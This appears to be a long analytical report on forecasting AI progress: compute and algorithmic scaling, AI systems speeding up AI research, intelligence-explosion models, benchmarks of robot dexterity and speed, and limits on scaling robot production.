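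Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested part of this relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in the computing power used to train them. On a log-log plot, time horizons rose in a nearly straight line as training compute grew about 10,000-fold. The line flattened a little at the top, perhaps because the largest models had too little training data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and do not consider the test decisive.

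Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks this kind of return on computing power is poor. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. The error falls roughly as R^(−0.05), where R is computing power, so halving the error takes 20 doublings of R, and 2^20 is about a million. If computing power grows tenfold a year, that takes six years. But the error measures how well a model predicts text, and a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large improvement in useful work.

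### Computing power and money

According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold. The training figures for individual models have become less certain since 2024 because companies publish little about them. These figures also cover only part of the computing power that companies use. In 2024, final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power, and experiments took most of the rest.

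Spending has the clearest limit of the three factors. At 2.5-fold growth a year, an industry that spent a thousandth of world output would be spending all of world output in less than eight years. Investors are likely to slow down long before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that investors would increase spending in smaller steps and check the returns on each before taking the next. Larger projects also take longer to turn into products, which delays the next round of investment.

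Whitfill and colleagues estimated how such a slowdown would affect time horizons. In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. OpenAI's own projections, as reported in 2025, showed its computing power growing more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than they otherwise would, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it would happen at the slower pace. The model assumes that computing power alone limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems speeding up research by themselves.

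Electricity and local politics can also limit computing power. Local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, projects worth $85 billion fell through. Safety concerns also led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training in 2026.

Even with enough chips and power, computing could become more expensive. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that demand from AI could raise the price tenfold or more. A tenfold rise would cancel almost six years of improvement in computing power per dollar. Patel expects high prices to last only until robots can build most of the supply chain.

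### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year:

| Improvement per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models |
| 3-fold | Initial training of language models in general |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development |
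| 6-fold | Modern models, judged by many benchmarks |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, in a 2026 estimate |

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They work out how much a model should have gained from extra computing power and attribute the rest of its improvement to better algorithms, so any error in the figure for computing power carries over into the estimate. The estimates also cover different stages of training. Those that leave out the stages after initial training, when a model that has learned to predict text is trained to reason and follow instructions, miss the gains made there.

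The highest estimate, a 10-fold annual improvement in algorithms, doesn't fit the other figures. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points, algorithms alone would add 15 points a year. The index has risen by only 14, so growth in computing power would have contributed nothing. Either the estimate is too high or each tenfold increase adds fewer than 15 points.

Forecasts depend even more on whether algorithms keep improving when computing power stops growing. The difference between small and large models in the table suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Under this formula, once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows, so progress would eventually stop if computing power stayed flat.

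### Longer answers, scarcer data

Developers can also improve results by having a model use more computing power for each answer, as reasoning models do. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year by one estimate and 13-fold by another, partly because suppliers compete. But the price of the best available result can rise meanwhile. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of Ord's essays, Ord suggests that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do, though he calls his evidence weak.

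Training data could become scarce too. Ord expects initial training to take a smaller share of computing power as developers run out of high-quality text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is actually progress in data, such as better filtering of text. They think filtering gives a one-time gain, but developers can keep making new practice problems for the later stages of training, and AI systems could help design them.

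Training on practice problems works best when a computer can check the answers. Ord therefore thinks that benchmark scores are a weaker guide to untested abilities than they were before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could improve faster and faster while broad ones keep improving at their old pace.

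### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that steady gains have depended on exponential growth in inputs, which cannot continue forever. Computing power is currently used for initial training, reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct results) and longer answers, and he argues that all three are approaching practical limits. He chose 2027 because he saw room for reinforcement learning to grow about tenfold before it used as much computing power as initial training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. He estimates that the contribution of growing computing power to AI progress will roughly halve.

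*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if investment stopped growing, algorithms would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. Together, these improvements would increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. The reply calls the resulting growth in capabilities "immense" and adds that developers have already twice found a new way to scale.

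The two sides disagree more about how to describe the numbers than about the numbers themselves. On the scale of the worked example, the reply's figures give growth of about 9 index points a year, down from the recent 14. If the contribution of computing power halves, as Ord suggests, and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, growth is 11 to 12 points a year. The reply describes growth as continuing, but its figures imply a larger slowdown than Ord's forecast because they assume that investment stops growing.

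Ord allows that new methods may add further S-curves and extend the trend, as happened with Moore's law. In the same thread, Ben West asked him whether continued straight-line progress through 2026 would be evidence of a new S-curve. Ord replied that he expected progress to slow only a little that year, and that METR's time horizons might keep rising because they take little account of cost. This makes his forecast hard to test on METR's chart alone. A test with a fixed budget for each task would be fairer.

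### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems carried out 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. Both figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

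How much AI speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spread their time over the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

The 1.9-fold acceleration described earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at speed more directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the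 current acceleration to AI assistance. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic's progress without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. Those who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, and if their productivity were what limits progress, Anthropic's models should have improved far more than twice as fast. Either the staff overestimated the benefit or something else, such as computing power for experiments, now limits the work. METR saw no significant bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot check this because, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of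 bottlenecks from the published report.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress": capabilities must improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz reports that in September 2026 Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's findings show Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

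### When growth becomes faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling. If a twofold speed-up cuts the doubling time from eight months to four and it then stays there, growth is still exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard model of research to show when this happens. In its simplest form, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

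dA/dt = k · A^φ

where k is a constant. The exponent φ combines two opposing effects. Researchers find the easy improvements first, which lowers φ, while more capable AI systems help them find new ones, which raises it. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If φ is 1.5, each takes 29% less time, so when the first doubling takes a year, the model reaches infinity after about 41 months. Real growth would hit some limit first.

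Cunningham and colleagues estimate that growth feeds itself in this way if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. They assumed that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the start of that period and a fourfold one at the end, a figure from a survey of Anthropic staff. That works out to 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

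Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the gap is much wider. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Using those gains in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives only 2% to 4% per point, which makes the loop about four to seven times too weak to sustain itself.

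Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's systems succeeded without help only 86% of the time, and he argues that independent research would require them to complete many such tasks in a row. If every task had an independent 86% chance of success, a system would complete ten in a row only 22% of the time and sixteen, or four hours' work, only 9% of the time. But by October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Naam is right that this is still far from reliable, but it is better than the calculation predicts, probably because the agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

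Patel, by contrast, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable addition to research-level results in about three years. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that both fields contain many easy discoveries for a persistent enough system. The comparison is strongest for improvements that a computer can test cheaply, but a new training method may need a large, expensive experiment to show whether it works.

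Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part comes to need almost no computing power, total efficiency can at most double, because the other part still uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also begins to improve the other part.

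## Are robots improving as fast as AI software?

Nobody can yet say whether robots as a whole are improving as fast as AI software, because no measure of robot ability has a record as long and consistent as METR's time horizons. Some results have come much sooner than experts expected. Running robots beat the human sprint record in 2026, and within months robots managed most of a list of household tasks that a roboticist had chosen for their difficulty. But robots that handle objects are still slow and often unreliable, and few have shown that they can work with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar places.

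### Faster than Usain Bolt

In August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. It had run times of 9.39 and 8.86 seconds earlier in the five-day event, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026). The best time at the previous year's Games was 21.50 seconds, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026).

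On those figures, robots became two and a half times as fast in a year, a doubling time of about nine months. But the same newspaper's report on the final, *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026), gives the 2025 time as "over 12 seconds", which would make the doubling time about two years.

Much of the gain came from simplifying the robots. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the builders had simplified the arms, hips and ankles and had fitted no wrists or hands. The winning robots could accelerate in a straight line but could not stop without crashing. Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.86 seconds, then hit a padded barrier and fell with sparks flying from its waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering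 at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone because balance and impacts become harder to manage at speed. He thought the fall raised more important questions, such as whether robots can stop safely and recover from mistakes.

The robots did worse in the Games' practical events, where they struggled with tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the non-sporting events the true test of a useful robot. A cable may lie at the wrong angle or a package may shift, and the robot has to notice and work out what to do. Running and dancing rarely require this, and they involve little handling of objects.

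### Why easy things are hard for robots

The computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move its pieces. Tasks that are hard for people, such as chess or mathematics, are often easier for machines than tasks that are easy for people, such as picking up a chess piece. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, offers two explanations in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The first is evolution. Our ancestors had to handle physical objects every day but rarely had to do mathematics, so we move skilfully without knowing how. Programmers can't write instructions for a skill they can't put into words.

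Physical Intelligence's other explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learn from text on the web, and nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. On this view, robots could learn such skills once someone records enough examples. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the explanation can be tested. If it is right, robots should improve quickly at tasks for which developers collect plenty of data, even if those tasks are awkward to program.

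### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), is the best overview of what robots can do. They chose 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation, and looked for the best robot at each, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that act without human control, which excludes most of today's factory robots because they repeat programmed movements. They rated each task at one of five levels of readiness.

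| Level | What robots have achieved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
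| Pilot deployment | Real work in a few places | Transporting a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Proven commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

Robots did well at navigation because small errors matter less there. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots also do well at warehouse picking, unlike other handling tasks, because the company can design the building around them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, which means fewer than ten failures per thousand items, and possibly only one.

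Robot demonstrations can fall far short of the whole job. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had handles made specially for it. Cooking robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but none had made a pasta dish or a salad from start to finish, or learned a new recipe from a few examples.

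Laundry was much closer to practical use. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. Commercial customers then used DYNA's robots to fold over 200,000 towels in three months. Mixed clothing is harder. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with items such as jeans, and its robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that started inside out.

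Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, almost a full shift, but one working at a tenth of human speed does only two hours' worth.

They think a bigger obstacle is generalisation, which means succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. In most demonstrations, a robot did a task its developers had trained it for, in a setting they had prepared. There were a few exceptions. One of Physical Intelligence's models folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try.

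These differences explain why headline success rates for robots vary so much, and why a rate means little without a description of the task and setting. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports Stanford University's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. That is compatible with DYNA's 99.4% success rate, because folding identical napkins is a much narrower problem than housework.

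### The Humanoid Olympics

A contest that roboticist Benjie Holson announced in September 2025 gives a better sense of pace than Rivière and Denain's description of a single moment. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, 2025) set 15 household tasks, from opening a door to peeling an orange, and Holson filmed himself doing each one. A general-purpose robot had to do the task on its own, in an uncut video, in no more than ten times the time he had taken.

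Robots were then learning mainly from demonstration. An operator steers a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Holson noted that this method lacked a sense of touch, information about force at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, and precision better than about 1 to 3 centimetres. He then chose tasks he thought would require at least one of these.

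On 22 December 2025, less than four months later, Physical Intelligence published solutions to ten of the tasks. Its robots used a key, spread peanut butter, turned a sock inside out and washed a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11, including an orange that a robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence did not count the orange because the rules forbade tools. Two other teams had opened a door with a round knob and rolled up a pair of socks, so robots had done 12 of the 15 tasks.

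Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. His estimate was wrong because he misjudged what the tasks required, not because of compound growth. In a passage reprinted in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he explained that he had thought spreading peanut butter needed force sensors and using a key needed a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and simple pincers. Holson told Scientific American that a camera near the gripper shows how far the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the model can infer the force from that.

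The contest required one good video, so it showed what robots could do at least once. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. If attempts are independent, a robot with that success rate would complete three such tasks in a row only 14% of the time. Holson also warned that a different table, sock or lighting might make a robot fail.

After the contest, he nevertheless shortened his forecast for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He went no lower because turning a successful video into a product takes years, as it did with self-driving cars.

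In January 2026 Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, putting a cover on a duvet and sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent. Several require quick movements, which none of the first tasks did. His post still listed no winners in late August. That is weak evidence of a slowdown, since he does not always update his posts and deliberately made these tasks harder.

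Three of the original tasks were also still open in January: hanging up a dress shirt, peeling an orange by hand, and going through one kind of self-closing door. In April the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). The dress shirt may take longest. In 2025 Holson estimated that it was 3 to 10 years away, and Physical Intelligence did not attempt it because its robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

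### The search for a doubling time

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on robot manipulation tasks. From July to October 2026, the best performance doubled every 53.9 days, with a confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The shortest doubling time METR has published for software is longer, at 89 days.

The record covers only about two doublings, too few to tell an exponential from a straight line or to support a forecast. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty about which models count as record-setters but doesn't account for whether those few months were typical. The best models already averaged 45% to 48%, so the score can double only once more before reaching its maximum.

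Those scores measure partial progress. The models typically moved steadily towards the goal until they succeeded, ran out of permitted actions or made an error they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table. A model that gets halfway through every task scores 50% without finishing any. A half-finished job may be worth nothing to a household or a factory, so these robots could remain nearly useless while their scores double, and then quickly become more useful.

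The longest comparable series for a physical machine comes from driving. In July 2025, METR calculated time horizons in several fields and found that they were doubling every two to six months for mathematics, science questions and software, but about every 20 months for Tesla's driver-assistance system. Over three years, a time horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of 3.5, while one that doubles every seven months, METR's figure for software, grows by a factor of 35.

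METR had to build the driving series differently. It took the average distance between the points where a human driver had to take over, converted it to driving time, and multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. If takeovers occur at a constant average rate, a car that averages 60 minutes between them has an even chance of going 42 minutes without one. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may have used the system mostly where they expected it to work. METR also had results for RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, but gave no doubling time for them in its text. So we can't use the slow rate for driving to judge how quickly robots are learning to fold clothes.

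Keeping a long record is much harder for robots than for software. METR can give the same task to every new model by copying a file. A robot test needs hardware, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that large-scale simulation avoids the resetting but is also expensive.

To reduce the cost, some researchers use tournaments. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, in which volunteers compare two robot-control systems at a time and the results determine each system's Elo rating, as in chess. Elo ratings show how often one system is expected to beat another, not how many tasks either can do, so they would not change if every system improved equally. Some teams have also undermined the comparisons by volunteering to assess systems and then leaving many of their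 assigned evaluations unfinished.

Companies' claims may not fill the gap, even though the tasks in their demonstrations have become much longer. In September 2025, Holson described recordings of 10 to 30 seconds. In early 2026 the robot maker Figure showed a humanoid performing 61 actions in a four-minute task, and in March Physical Intelligence announced tasks longer than ten minutes. Going from 30 seconds to ten minutes in six months would mean that task length doubled every six weeks.

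However, these durations do not form a time horizon, because they come from different companies and tasks and do not share a common success rate. They also measure how long the robot takes, not how long a person would take. A robot that is 3 to 10 times slower than a person takes ten minutes to do a job that a person finishes in one to three minutes.

### Data, contact and hardware

The first argument for slow progress is about data. Researchers have asked whether robots follow scaling laws, formulas in which a system's error falls by a fixed percentage each time its training data or computing power doubles. Before *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) measured them, these laws were well established for language and images but largely unexplored for robots.

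Even a reliable scaling law would not give a doubling time, because it relates performance to data, and a forecaster would also need to know how fast the data will grow. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data as the last. A company whose data doubled every year would therefore take 3.3 years per step, and one whose data grew tenfold a year would take one year. Either way, progress in generalisation would be linear. Language models had a head start because the text they learned from already existed, whereas companies have to record much of their robot data one movement at a time.

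Handling objects adds another difficulty. A robot that crosses a room can mostly avoid touching things, but a robot that spreads butter has to press hard enough to move the butter without tearing the bread. Simulations reproduce navigation more accurately than they reproduce these forces, so developers cannot simply replace real practice with simulated practice. Cameras have turned out to be a better substitute for touch than Holson expected. It is still unclear whether they are enough for finer work, and he considers touch sensors far behind cameras in quality and cost.

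Better software also can't remove every mechanical limit. Physical Intelligence needs a narrower gripper before its robot can attempt the dress shirt. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Several robots at the Beijing Games fell or crashed into barriers, and some caught fire. Walter thinks robots still lack a hand that is both dexterous and robust.

### Learning new tasks from less data

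The strongest evidence for faster progress is that robots that have already learned many tasks now need much less data to learn a new one. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of data for most of the Olympic tasks to fine-tune (train further) a model already broadly trained to control robots. For comparison, it trained an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots, on the same tasks. The robot model succeeded 52% of the time and made 72% progress on average, while the vision-language model never succeeded and made 9% progress.

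Rivière and Denain report that the Toyota Research Institute tested one broadly trained model against specialists, each trained for a single task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The general model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks. If this pattern holds, each new skill makes the next one easier to learn, and each step in Holson's rule could take less than ten times the effort of the one before.

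Nine hours per task is still too much for a home robot that needs hundreds of skills and must cope with new pots, furniture and bedding. The savings also apply to learning a task in the first place, and may not extend to performing it reliably. Physical Intelligence says it did not do everything possible to raise its success rates. It expects robots to learn increasingly from human videos and their own practice, which would reduce the need for operators.

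### Could general AI models leapfrog robot models?

General AI models could also speed up robotics without requiring more robot data. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) first notes that general AI and robotics are only loosely connected today. Robotics companies use small vision-language models to interpret commands and recognise objects. These models are already good enough, so a better general model usually doesn't produce a better robot.

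According to this argument, a general model above some level of ability might control a robot directly or greatly improve the way developers train robot models. Progress would then no longer depend on the scaling laws of today's robot models, and forecasts based on those laws would be too low. This is only a possibility, and the argument leaves the required level of ability unspecified.

The 54-day doubling is some evidence for direct control, because it comes from general-purpose models and the newer ones usually did much better. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could misuse the company's models, found that direct control still needs much improvement. General models performed far better when they worked through a vision-language-action model, a specialised system that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

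Even then, the general model and the specialised system together did slightly worse overall than the specialised system alone. Earlier general models interfered so much that the specialised system lost most of its performance. The best current ones interfere less and are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail, so they have closed most of the gap. The strongest general models already improved results on tasks that the specialised system could not do alone. If they begin to help on ordinary tasks too, robots could improve with each new release of a general AI model, even if the supply of robot data hardly grows.

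## How fast can capable robots spread?

Robots will spread much more slowly than the software that controls them, because someone has to build each machine. Within hours, a company can send a better AI model to every compatible robot it has sold, but building more robots takes far longer. In 2025 manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, while billions of people do physical work. Even at ten million a year, building a billion would take a century. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, their numbers would still grow only as fast as factories and suppliers could produce them and their parts.

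### Robot production in 2025

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind the world makes and how quickly output has grown since 2022. The last column converts the paper's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
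| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

The recent growth rate of humanoid robot output is a poor guide to future production. If it continued, output would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. But growing from a few hundred machines to a few thousand takes little new factory space, and a handful of large orders can change the growth rate. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the machines can't yet do much useful work, so their orders are weak evidence of how many robots a warehouse or a household would buy.

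The trend is still somewhat informative. Humanoid makers have had little reason to invest in automated production lines, but if the robots become useful, such investment could keep output growing quickly. Denain and Rivière trust the trend more for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90% on these robots, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

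Extrapolations for the other robots need care too. Denain and Rivière's figures for 2031 include 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots, both more than four times what the doubling times in the table would produce.

### How wars have sped up production

A robot that could replace a manual worker cheaply would cause a surge in demand. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. The table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after demand surged. An increase from 1.25 to 2.8, for example, means yearly growth rose from 25% to 180%.

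| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

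The range taken as typical, a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2, leaves out both the rubber and the drones. Rubber production started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry. The drones had a low ratio, yet production began in small workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

Denain and Rivière then imagined that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. Three years of growth at wartime rates would bring output to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

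It is hard to say whether basing this estimate on wars makes it too high or too low. Governments at war can order a car factory to build tanks, which no robot company can do. But the market for a machine that does most manual work could be far larger than the market for tanks.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière got a lower figure by working out what a manufacturer would need, starting with factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, and a robot factory in China might take six to nine months with unlimited money. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though converting an existing car factory takes six to ten months. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity.

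Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. This calculation starts from a plant that the American company Agility Robotics designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will make 6,000, at least 12 times what it makes now. That is about as many robots per square foot as car factories produce vehicles, which makes the assumption more credible.

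The other main constraint is the supply of reducers, gearboxes that trade speed for turning force. Robots need them because electric motors spin fast but with little force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In Denain and Rivière's reference design, six are planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the hips. The world makes about three million precision planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Cameras are much less of a constraint, since a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the supply.

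Suppliers can make more reducers. Making them requires micrometre precision but no clean rooms, and current expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Dexterous hands could lower that number. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers.

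| Method | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Recent trend, 2031 | 75 million |
| Recent trend, end of 2030 | about 35 million |
| Wartime growth rates, end of 2030 | 10–30 million |
| Factories and reducers, end of 2030 | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |

The last row assumes a surge in demand, yet the trend is still at least three times too high. Even reaching the plausible range would require output to double every six to eight months for three years. Humanoid production could grow exponentially under these constraints, but the present rate is very unlikely to last until 2031.

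These estimates also make some companies' promises look impossible. The head of one humanoid company has said its robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. If output grew steadily to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, only about 8 million humanoids would exist worldwide.

### Self-driving promises

Factories account for only part of the delay. Turning a good demonstration into a service can also take a long time, as it has with self-driving cars, even when the vehicles are easy to buy.

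In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) recalls this and two promises from the following year. Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked 20 such predictions by executives, and his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

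Self-driving cars worked most of the time within a few years, but streets produce an enormous number of rare situations. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

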